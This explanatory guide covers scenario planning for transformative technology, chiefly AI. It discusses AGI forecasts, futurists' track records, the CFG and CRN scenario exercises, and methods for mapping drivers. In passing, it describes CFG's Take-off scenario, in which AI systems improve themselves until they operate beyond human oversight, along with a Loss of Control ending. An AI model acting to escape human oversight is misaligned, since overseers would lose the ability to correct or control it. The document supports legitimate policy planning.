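# Scenario planning for transformative technology: how to map technical, social and political change and work with futurists

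## What scenario planning is, and why plan for more than one future

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners describe several different futures in some detail, explain how each could come about, and then check how their plan would fare in each. Armed forces, governments and companies have used it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly for decisions that take years to carry out and are hard to undo. The usual alternative is single-outcome planning, in which planners choose the future that seems most likely and make a plan that works only if that future arrives.

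Scenario planning suits transformative technologies, meaning those able to change the economy, politics or security on the scale of industrialisation, because they have so few precedents. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past cases, but there is no comparable record for nuclear war or the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but definitions differ, and forecasts depend on which one is used.

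### Scenario, forecast, prediction and vision

People often mix up these four words in everyday speech, so it helps to see all four applied to one example. The AI Futures Project, a group of researchers who publish forecasts of AI progress, calls one milestone the Automated Coder. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The examples below put that milestone in each of the four forms, and their dates and percentage are invented.

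| Form | The example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2028. | No such system exists on 1 January 2029. |
| Forecast | There is a 40 percent chance that an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2028. | Of many events to which the same forecaster gave 40 percent, far more or far fewer than 40 in 100 happen. |
| Scenario | During 2027 one company's agents take over its routine programming. Rivals copy it within months and stop hiring junior engineers. In 2028 the company finds that its remaining engineers slow the agents down, and moves them to other work. | One of the steps could not follow from the step before. |
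| Vision | In 2035 AI writes nearly all software, outside inspectors can halt any system that misbehaves, and former programmers have work they like. | The people who would live in that world do not want it. |

A scenario describes how a future could come about, without claiming that it will. A government reading the scenario in the table can ask what it would do in the months when junior hiring stops, a question the 40 percent figure alone would not prompt.

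Writers on the method have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To test this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched a library of scenario literature going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, discarded those that weren't really definitions, and counted the words in the remaining 77. The definitions overlapped a good deal. They describe a scenario as a possible and coherent story or description, set in the future, about outside events that the planner does not control. It also belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in ways that matter. Most of the literature in the library came from one school, Intuitive Logics, the discussion-based approach that grew up around the oil company Shell, so the count is better evidence of agreement inside that school than across the field.

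Using a set of scenarios matters in practice because readers tend to mistake a single scenario for a prediction. In early 2025, five researchers from the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a storyline that assigns dates to AI developments and has two possible endings. In *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), Observer correctly described it as a scenario document, but a few lines later referred to "that prophesied AGI moment".

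Scenarios also differ in the direction of their reasoning. An exploratory scenario works forward from the present to what could happen, while a normative scenario works backward from a future that somebody wants (or, in some accounts, fears) to how the world could get there. A normative scenario based on the vision in the table would work backward from inspectors having the power to halt an AI system in 2035. A legislature probably has to pass the law by 2032, engineers need to have the testing tools ready before that, and somebody has to start training inspectors about now.

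*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), is an exploratory example that describes five futures built on six critical uncertainties. The scenarios deliberately leave out policy interventions because they are meant for testing policies, and officials cannot learn much about a new policy from a future in which the government has already adopted it. The drawback is that governments in these scenarios do not intervene, while real governments seldom stand by for long.

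Exploratory scenarios seem to contain some human values, because somebody chose which futures were worth writing down. Some scholars disagree and hold that they contain none.

### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation for the US military, began writing scenarios in the 1950s. He described possible wars as if people in the future were looking back on them. The word "scenario" came from film, where Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay". By one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to Kahn because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn apparently liked it because it emphasised making up a story rather than forecasting. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" meant to draw attention to causes and decision points, which is still a fair description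 of what planners want from them.

Gaston Berger was doing similar work in France in the same years. He founded the Centre d'Études Prospectives, where he developed *la prospective*, a normative method that described desirable futures and was meant to guide public policy. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and moved from studying war to social questions. By the 1970s, large companies including General Electric and Shell had adopted scenario planning, and the 1973 oil shock made Shell its best-known user.

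### The case against planning for one future

It makes sense to plan for more than one future because informed people disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and what it will be like.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. It last asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by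 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

The "if" is easy to overlook. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though this is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers. The remaining 40 percent covers AGI arriving later this century, in a later century or never.

Other people give much earlier dates. The investor Nathan Benaich closed his *State of AI Report* of October 2026 with the prediction "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI. In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) asks how anyone could score the prediction a year later. Lee compares it with the AI Futures Project's April 2026 forecast, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the Automated Coder in 2028. The project later moved its dates slightly earlier again.

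*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, reviews AGI forecasts from across the wider field. (Language models did most of the drafting; the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

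Part of this spread comes from how the questions are worded. The two survey medians are from the same survey but are 69 years apart because the questions differ, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. But they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree sharply. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the institute's panel was disagreement between experts and about half was each expert's own uncertainty. So even a planner who knew which expert to trust would still face a wide range.

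The estimates have also changed over time. The survey median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. But *AI 2027* moved its estimate for AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032, in February 2026, when it put progress at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, according to Observer. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable.

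Suppose a government has to decide this year about an agency to inspect AI systems. The agency takes eight years to build, and ministers plan for the middle estimate, 2050, so work starts in 2042. On the panel's figures, there is roughly one chance in five that AGI will have existed for at least three years by then. The plan also fails if AI levels off and spreads as thousands of small, cheap tools, because the agency will open with staff trained to inspect a few enormous systems when the problems come from the small ones. The middle estimate may also be a date that no expert expects. If half of them say 2030 and half say 2070, the average is still 2050.

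A good forecaster would object that this misuses forecasts, and would be partly right. A planner can improve the plan without scenarios by using the whole range of probabilities and weighing the harm of being ready too early or too late. Suppose each year of being unprepared after AGI arrives is four times as bad as each year of keeping a finished agency waiting. The best date to be ready is then when the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. On the panel's figures, that is 2039, eleven years before the median.

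The calculation cannot settle what the agency should be for, because it takes the agency's job as given and covers only when to open it. But the futures in dispute differ in kind: one dominant company, two governments in a race, or capable models that anyone can download. The calculation also relies on probabilistic forecasts, which have recently shifted by more than a decade in a single year. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. Those planners prepare for such events even when they disagree about how likely they are.

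The case for planning for several futures depends on the decision being urgent and hard to reverse. If a ministry can wait until the dispute settles, it should probably wait. If it can easily change course later, a single plan with regular revisions will do. Where forecasters broadly agree, as they do about how many eighteen-year-olds a country will have in ten years, writing five scenarios is a waste of effort.

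### A worked set, and the case for choosing

*Advanced AI* (2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, applies scenario planning to AI from start to finish. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote it mainly for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025, and they say it is not predictive. Its five scenarios range from Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications, to Take-off, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they operate beyond human oversight. The others include Big AI, where a few companies control the market, and Arms race, where the United States and China compete for a military edge. Each scenario has two possible endings. In the web edition, *The future of AI*, Plateau can end in "A bright winter", with cheap tools that most people have learned to live with, or in "Decentralised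 mayhem", with hackers running powerful models that nobody can withdraw.

A reader given ten endings might reasonably ask which of them to worry about. With limited attention, a minister who reads about five futures may not prepare properly for any of them. Some people also suspect that scenario writers want to avoid being judged on accuracy. Benaich has to grade his own predictions every autumn, and Lee reports that in the latest round two of the ten came true, five partly did and three missed. Scenario writers are never scored this way, because they don't claim that any of their scenarios will come true.

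Events since the CFG study partly support this objection. In Plateau, progress in AI capabilities has flattened by late 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts for the eighteen months up to October 2026, nearly the same period, and found that AI had advanced faster than almost everyone expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a smaller example. One test measures the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the figure had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his finding favours his earlier view, although he also judges his own forecasts too slow. If he is right, an organisation that gave Plateau a fifth of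 its attention in 2025 used some of that attention badly.

But it is hard to see how the organisation could have known. By Todd's scoring, the superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. The leaders of AI companies came closest, but they had an obvious commercial reason to sound optimistic. A planner in April 2025 who sensibly used track record to choose a single future would have picked one of the slower ones. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of tools for thinking about where AI may go, Avin says that none of the tools predicts reliably, but that considering a wider range of futures leaves people less open to surprise.

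The charge of dodging is harder to answer. Practitioners disagree about whether scenarios should carry probabilities, and leaving them out can be a way of avoiding an argument. Planners still have to judge how much each scenario matters, though. A ministry that spends most of its money preparing for Take-off and a little on Plateau has judged that Take-off matters more. That judgement rests partly on likelihood, and critics can challenge that part only if somebody writes it down.

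## Framing the exercise and working with futurists

Before anyone writes a scenario, the people paying for the exercise have to settle whose decision it should help, how many years it should cover, and what would count as the technology having arrived. They also have to choose who does the work. Many bring in a futurist, someone who professionally runs or writes studies of possible futures, though people have argued for years about whether futurists do this well.

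### Whose decision, and over how many years

Two people can read the same scenario and reasonably make different decisions. Sarma and colleagues mention a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. "Scenarios for policymakers" is therefore a broad brief, though CFG more or less followed it. A broad brief suits a public reference work, but each reader then has to work out which parts are relevant to their own decision.

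A single client can be much more specific. The AI inspection agency from the previous section takes eight years to build, so if the minister approves it in 2027, it opens in 2035. Scenarios that stop in 2030 would end before the agency opened, and even CFG's Loss of Control ending, which runs to 2032, would be three years short. That ending is long enough, though, for a decision about next year's research grants. A reasonable rule is to run the scenarios until a few years after the decision takes effect.

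### What is supposed to arrive

People who say "when AGI arrives" can mean dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, and CFG's initial list of 25 factors happens to include a measure that fits each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | A measure from CFG's list |
|---|---|---|
| Capability existence | A system with the ability exists, probably only inside the company that built it. | AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it. |
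| Operational deployment | People use the ability in ordinary products and work. | More than a billion people use AI every week. |
| Onset of societal transformation | The effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. | AI has raised US unemployment by at least five percentage points. |

AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. A researcher can predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both can be right. The gap between stages has sometimes lasted decades. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may not take as long, because software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch.

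The right stage to plan around depends on the decision. Officials responsible for safety and security need to plan around the first stage, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it. Officials who plan schools and job training can usually wait for signs of the third. The first stage is hard to plan around, though, because Sarma and colleagues define it by the system's existence, which outsiders may not learn of for months. They also doubt that laboratory tests can establish whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities that matter most.

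A group that skips this step can waste a lot of time. In 2024 wargames cited by Sarma and colleagues, the players' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Players who seem to disagree about policy may just be picturing different machines. False agreement is probably harder to notice, since people who agree on a recommendation seldom check that they meant the same thing.

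AGI is probably the wrong target for the inspection agency. One of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues review compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, and by that measure GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Another requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. But a system could fall short of both definitions and still help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. The ministry would do better to write its scenarios about the arrival of that specific ability.

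### The cost of taking eight months

CFG began inviting experts in July and August 2024, showed them a first draft in September, and held its structured feedback sessions in November. Experts who had missed the sessions sent comments or took calls between January and April 2025, when CFG stopped adding new material.

In November 2024, the same month as the feedback sessions, the American presidential election settled one of the 25 factors on CFG's original list. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, which made the American lead look smaller. CFG revised its scenarios and gave Take-off a new ending, in which more companies in more countries build advanced AI. But it made these changes without another round of structured review, so outsiders checked the newest material in the study least.

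An exercise of that length would probably become outdated sooner now. Sarma and colleagues, who did most of their drafting between October and December 2025, report that four leading companies released major models within 25 days of one another during those months.

Working quickly has drawbacks too. CFG's draft of the Arms race scenario assumed that competition between governments over AI would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two sides might instead settle into a long, wary rivalry, and CFG wrote both endings. A six-week exercise might have missed the second possibility. A planner can keep most of the benefit by fixing the cut-off date at the start and reserving some of the experts' time for after it, so that someone outside the team reads the final changes.

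### What futurists do

Anyone can use the title "futurist", because no country licenses futurists. A few universities teach the subject, including the University of Houston, which offers a master's degree in foresight, and the field has membership bodies such as the Association of Professional Futurists and the World Futures Studies Federation. The label covers physicists, inventors, writers of popular bestsellers and consultants who run workshops for ministries.

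A futurist's job differs from that of a domain expert, who knows how chip factories or arms treaties work, and from that of a forecaster, who puts probabilities on defined events and is scored once the outcomes are known. A good futurist may be mediocre at both of those jobs.

Part of the work is scanning, or reading widely for early signs of change in places specialists don't look. John Naisbitt made this famous in his book *Megatrends*. He measured how much space newspapers gave to each topic, on the theory that the space for news is fixed and a new topic has to push out an old one. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022 and found that Naisbitt had a better general sense of direction than most, but that his predictions were too vague to score. The same seems true of scanning in general, which can suggest what a scenario should cover but is little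 help in estimating how likely any of it is.

Futurists also know the methods and can run a group without letting the most senior person settle every question. The Delphi method, an old technique for this, has experts answer questions separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. CFG, whose team included people who had done foresight work for the European Union and elsewhere, used only part of this method. Its experts commented on drafts in writing and then debated them online. Open debate brings out more arguments, but it loses the anonymity that helps junior analysts contradict famous ones.

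The futurist's job also includes noticing what everyone else in the room takes for granted. An outsider can ask without looking foolish why an arms race has to end in war, or what happens to the plan if the technology is ten years late. The futurist may also write the final story, since a scenario that nobody believes or finishes reading won't change a decision.

Domain experts are still better placed than futurists to say what a chip factory can produce by 2030. In a sensible division of labour, the client states the decision and the options, the domain experts can veto any step they think could not happen, and the futurist runs the process and drafts the text. If the exercise needs probabilities, they should come from people with a scored forecasting record.

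The client should write most of this down before hiring anyone. For the inspection agency, the brief might look like this, with invented details:

- The decision is whether to build the full agency, start only a training scheme for inspectors, or wait two years. The minister decides in June 2027.
- The scenarios run to 2038.
- The thing that arrives is an AI system, released or not, with which an amateur could break into a hospital's computers.
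- At least one scenario describes a future in which no such system appears before 2038.
- Nothing that happens after 31 March goes in, and two experts who have not seen the drafts read the final version in April.
- No more than a third of the experts have written or reviewed other AI scenarios. The report lists everyone's employer and funders.
- If the authors reject an expert's objection, they print it in an appendix with their reasons.

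### How often futurists are right

The usual argument against hiring futurists is that they are nearly always wrong. Two attempts to check this, both from 2022, reached different conclusions.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to score. Most of the people on the list had been too vague or had written about dates too far off, and he could give only three a meaningful percentage score. In the other attempt, Arb Research, a small research firm, scored the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned that work. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted thoughtful people who were famous for something other than being right. He also reports the score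 of a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener.

| Whose predictions | What the scorers used | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his dated predictions, up to 2019 (Luu) | 4 of 59 | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Roughly the first half of a 1997 book (Luu) | not given | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon | A 1998 book (Luu) | not given | 10% |
| Isaac Asimov | Non-fiction, looking 30 years ahead or more (Arb) | 23 of 52 | 44% |
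| Arthur C. Clarke | The same (Arb) | 129 of 277 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | The same (Arb) | 19 of 60 | 32% |
| Kahn and Wiener | *The Year 2000* (a 2002 paper) | not given | about 45% |

Kurzweil's accuracy score of 7 percent is startling because Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, had claimed 86 percent for what Luu says is the same list. Kaku's 3 percent seems to come from a small sample. Luu says the figure would double if he gave full credit for one prediction he marked half right, which implies that he scored about 17 predictions and gave the others no credit.

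Asimov's record illustrates what these numbers mean. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks getting about half of such detailed guesses right is impressive. Arb's own verdict, in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), is that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

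Luu disagrees, mostly with how the predictions were marked. Arb sorted them into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left the last group out of his percentages. Luu would drop only the ambiguous ones and count near misses as wrong. If everything in that group counts as wrong, which is harsher than Luu proposes, Asimov's score falls to 35 percent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. Luu also found that Arb had marked some passages "unambiguously right" although they hardly predict anything, such as a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

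A second disagreement, over Kurzweil's record, shows how much the scoring method can matter. Volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky pooled all the votes, 12 percent of which were "true", and called the record "mediocre" to "fine". Luu averaged the votes for each prediction and found only three that rounded to "true". Luu's method is better because the volunteers chose which predictions to rate, and pooling gives more weight to the ones that attracted more votes.

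Someone with no stake in the argument could in principle score the predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used a language model to extract and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of these matched predictions Arb had scored. The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of them, and its scores were generally harsher. This suggests that Arb scored somewhat generously, though ten predictions are too few to be sure.

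Karnofsky used the results to argue that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously, so he had a reason to find futurists respectable. Luu compared the futurists with a few more accurate people, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. He acknowledges that picking these people from memory weakens the comparison.

Even under the more lenient scoring, nobody in the table got half their predictions right. But a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. A planner can't learn much about the future from someone who only predicts that extreme events won't happen. Kurzweil's few correct predictions were also of this kind, including one that there would be no global economic collapse.

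Luu's explanation of why the predictions missed is more useful to a client than the percentages. He found that the futurists relied on one or two big ideas and knew their subjects only superficially. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but didn't consider how that would affect demand for lines. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would soon rise by more than a year every year. An actuary could quickly have told him the actual rise, which Luu puts at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide rise coming from poorer countries catching up.

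None of these scores measures skill at running a scenario exercise. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were novelists, and the Wikipedia list included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the musician Laurie Anderson, neither of whom would be an obvious choice to run a workshop on export controls. Kahn is the exception because he invented the method, yet fewer than half of his forecasts were right. Shell and General Electric still adopted the method, but this is only weak evidence that it works, because companies also adopt many methods that don't.

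A proper test would give two similar panels the same question, one led by a futurist and the other by a competent civil servant, and have judges compare the results without knowing which was which. Until someone does that on a reasonable scale, the claim that futurists improve the process rests mostly on the word of futurists and their clients. The scores do support the narrower conclusion that a client should not let a futurist supply the technical premises unless somebody who knows the subject has checked them.

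When interviewing futurists, a client could also ask them to describe an exercise that went badly and say what they changed afterwards. Luu noticed that accurate predictors tend to be hard on themselves, and Yegge complained that people had marked him too generously. By contrast, the well-known futurists made a great many predictions and afterwards talked about the ones that came true.

### Eight stories about nanofactories

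In 2007, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), a small American research and advocacy group, ran an exercise on molecular manufacturing, the idea that tiny machines could build products molecule by molecule. Enough time has passed to check the exercise's main assumption. CRN imagined a tabletop factory that could build a copy of itself in less than a day. If the number of factories doubled every day, starting from one, and material and power never ran out, there would be more than a billion after 30 days. CRN worried about how this would affect war, trade and the environment.

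The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) defined the target of its scenario exercise in an exemplary way. In *Nanotechnology Tomorrows*, the introduction to the scenarios, CRN complains that people use "nanotechnology" for almost anything sufficiently small, and that most of what they mean by it is harmless or dangerous only in familiar ways. CRN therefore limited the exercise to molecular manufacturing and explained why it and these other technologies need different rules.

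In January, the project had a dozen experts from four countries, according to *Treder's CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They worked under Mike Treder, a co-founder of CRN, and aimed to describe worlds set around 2020. By the end of the year, more than 50 people from six continents had taken part as collaborators, according to the announcement ScienceBlog carried. CRN calls them "potential collaborators" in its introduction and lists 30 names in the working group. Participants met over several months by conference call, internet chat and shared documents, which was unusual at the time.

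The best-known futurist among them, Jamais Cascio, was CRN's Director of Impacts Analysis, not an outsider brought in to challenge it. Treder and his co-founder Chris Phoenix were also in the working group. The list doesn't include employers, so readers can't tell how many of the other 27 members had a reason to doubt the project's premise.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published eight scenarios in December 2007. The first, introduced in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), is about a hidden weapons programme. Others include *Positive Expectations* and *Breaking the Fever*, in which global warming turns out far worse than the models had shown. Some are written as documents from the future, such as an official inquiry into the origins of a crisis (*Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing Analysis*) and a reporter's notes from 2013 to 2018.

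CRN's only guideline for the group was that nanofactories should arrive by 2022, but nobody has built one so far.

CRN said clearly that the scenarios were not predictions, but it also wrote that molecular manufacturing could be expected "relatively soon" and that the uncertain part was how it would emerge. As evidence, it cited a new technology roadmap, a call by the US National Research Council for experiments, and some British and American research funding. This evidence showed that serious people wanted to do the research, but not that a working factory was 15 years away.

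CRN also gave its readers sound advice to compare the scenarios and look for responses that would hold up in several of them. A government that followed this advice might have created an agency to inspect nanofactories because it looked useful in all eight. The agency would have had nothing to inspect. Comparing the scenarios could not have revealed this problem, because all eight wrongly assumed that nanofactories would exist by then.

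CRN acknowledged that its 15-year timetable was "arguably optimistic", but kept to it in all eight of its stories. A ninth, in which molecular manufacturing stalled and the money went elsewhere, would have helped. CFG's Plateau serves this purpose in its set. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue, and they do not develop a scenario in which AI stagnates. They acknowledge this and list possible causes of stagnation, including tighter credit and a public backlash.

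The mix of participants was probably partly to blame. An advocacy group that exists to warn about a technology has little reason to spend time on futures in which the technology never arrives, and the group's own futurist was badly placed to insist that it do so.

Writing a scenario as a story can add events that the technology would not cause. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Negative Drivers* is subtitled "A story of death and redemption in three acts". A play like that needs a disaster and a recovery whether or not the technology would produce either. One way to check a scenario is to list its events without the characters and give the cause of each. If an event is there only because the plot needed it, the scenario has stopped being analysis at that point. Readers enjoy the dramatic version more, and clients like to hear that their report was gripping, so a futurist paid by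 the client has some reason to keep the plot as it is.

### Who sits on the panel

CFG chose its panel more carefully than CRN seems to have. It invited people from academia, civil society and government, and left out anyone with a direct tie to the AI industry so that commercial interests would not shape the scenarios. It looked for different specialities, including Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological weapons, and published the panel members' names.

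CFG says there were 20 experts, but its appendix names 18, three of them its own senior fellows. CFG also thanks Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, for contributing several experts, but the appendix lists nobody from there. The list gives affiliations but not disciplines, so it is hard to tell whether the panel included the economists and historians of technology that Sarma and colleagues find missing from AI forecasting generally.

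An exercise that leaves out the industry misses early evidence, because the first of the three stages happens inside a company and its employees see it first. Luu recalls that in 2012 quite a few people at Google thought it obvious that the company should bet heavily on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. But these employees also have shares and a reason to make their employer's product sound important. A sensible compromise is to interview them and publish what they said, but give them no say in which scenarios are included.

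The bigger difficulty is that much of CFG's panel came from a small circle of people who were writing AI scenarios themselves. Panel members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* the same month CFG finished. Two others had worked for Convergence Analysis, which has its own scenario programme. CFG also belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, a study group founded by Convergence Analysis, where researchers regularly met to criticise each other's drafts.

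The overlap extends to the content. One of CFG's four models for how to write scenarios was a story Kokotajlo published in 2021. CFG generally took its upper limit on the computing power AI developers could use each year from *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo, among others, for comments on their RAND report, and a RAND researcher sat on CFG's panel.

There is nothing improper about this. The field is small, knowledgeable critics improve a scenario, and people in the same circle do not always agree. But when CFG and *AI 2027* both describe AI that speeds up AI research, a reader should not count that as two independent findings.

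A standard statistical formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the year in which something will happen, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. For 18 experts, that is about four if the correlation is 0.2 and slightly under two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for CFG's panel, and its experts were criticising drafts rather than estimating dates. Still, adding a nineteenth expert from the same circle would achieve very little, while one from outside it could help a good deal.

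CFG's experts saw a draft before they gave their views, and people who are given five scenarios tend to suggest improvements to those five. Before sending a draft, the planner can ask each expert to write a page on the futures that worry them and the assumptions they are confident in. This takes each expert perhaps an hour.

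## Mapping how technical, social and political changes affect one another

The experts' pages will mention dozens of factors that could matter, such as chip exports, an election, hospital budgets or a frightening accident. The planner has to work out which of them shape the future being studied and how they affect one another. Planners call these factors drivers, and they call the values a driver can take its states. For example, "AI progress" could be a driver with the states "fast" and "slow".

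Most people can follow one influence at a time but lose track when effects feed back on their causes. For example, faster AI development may frighten the public into demanding laws that slow it down. The fear may then fade and the laws lapse, so development speeds up again. Planners draw maps mainly to catch such loops, because a scenario writer who misses one may describe a future that could not last.

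### Listing the drivers

It helps to list technical, social, economic and political drivers separately, because otherwise a group of engineers will probably list many technical drivers and little else beyond "regulation". The AI inspection agency's scenarios concern an AI system that an amateur could use to break into a hospital's computers. Its lists might include the drivers below. All the details are invented.

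| Field | Too vague | Something an observer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | AI gets good at hacking | In an independent test, half of a group with no security training use an AI system to break into a copy of a hospital's network within a week. |
| Social | People worry about AI | In three national polls in a row, most people want the government to stop the release of stronger AI systems. |
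| Economic | Cyberattacks get expensive | Two of the five largest insurers refuse to cover hospitals against attacks made with AI. |
| Political | The government gets tough | A law in force lets inspectors block the release of an AI system. |

Someone who missed the workshop should be able to say which state each driver was in during any given year. Putting numbers in the definition may not be enough to make this possible. CFG counts its driver "guardrails against misuse" as true if the guardrails are good enough to prevent misuse that kills more than a million people, does more than $100 billion of damage or shifts an election by more than 3 percent. But a year without such a disaster looks the same whether the guardrails held or nobody tried to get past them. Another driver on the list is easier to judge. It is true once anyone can download a model that took more than 10^27 arithmetic operations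 to train, which outsiders can at least estimate.

CFG also gives contradictory definitions of one driver, a narrow American lead over China. In its table of drivers, CFG defines this as the leading American developer being less than a year ahead, but in its account of how it built the scenarios, it has the United States at least a year ahead. This is probably a drafting slip, but readers can't tell which definition the team had in mind when it judged which drivers could occur together.

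Who makes the list affects what goes on it. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. They note that experts have traditionally done most of the work of spotting technology's risks and that earlier research found this work prone to bias, so they recommend including laypeople and experts from neighbouring fields. A hospital's night manager might add a driver that AI researchers would miss, such as whether the wards can still run on paper for a week.

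### Three ways to draw the influences

The quickest method is the futures wheel. The group writes an event in the middle of a sheet, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in a second ring. If insurers stop covering hospitals against AI attacks, hospitals may ask the government to pay, and small ones may disconnect their scanners from the internet. In the second ring, the finance ministry demands a say in hospital security, and patients wait longer for scan results. Beginners can do this in half an hour, and it gets them to think beyond the first consequence that occurs to them. But the lines only run outwards, so the wheel can't show feedback, such as insurers returning because the ministry has introduced new security rules.

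A causal diagram can show feedback loops. Each driver appears once, with an arrow to every driver it affects. The arrow is marked plus if an increase in the first driver increases the second, and minus if it decreases the second. To find loops, the group follows the arrows until they return to where they started, then counts the minus signs. If the number is even or zero, the loop is reinforcing, meaning that a change leads to more change in the same direction. If the number is odd, the loop is balancing, meaning that a change leads to effects that counteract it. For example, if fast AI progress alarms the public (plus), alarm leads to strict controls (plus), and strict controls slow progress (minus), the loop is balancing because it has one minus sign.

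A small diagram is useful because a minister can understand it at a glance, but it is harder to interpret when loops have opposite effects. For example, fast progress may also make governments reluctant to impose controls, because they fear falling behind a rival. Light controls then speed up progress, creating a reinforcing loop. The diagram now contains one loop that speeds AI up and another that slows it down, but it doesn't show which is stronger.

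The cross-impact matrix is a table in which every driver has both a row and a column. In each cell, the group records how it thinks the row's driver affects the column's, even if there is no effect. This makes people consider pairs that nobody would have thought to connect with an arrow. But it is slow, because *n* drivers make *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, which is 72 for nine drivers and 600 for 25.

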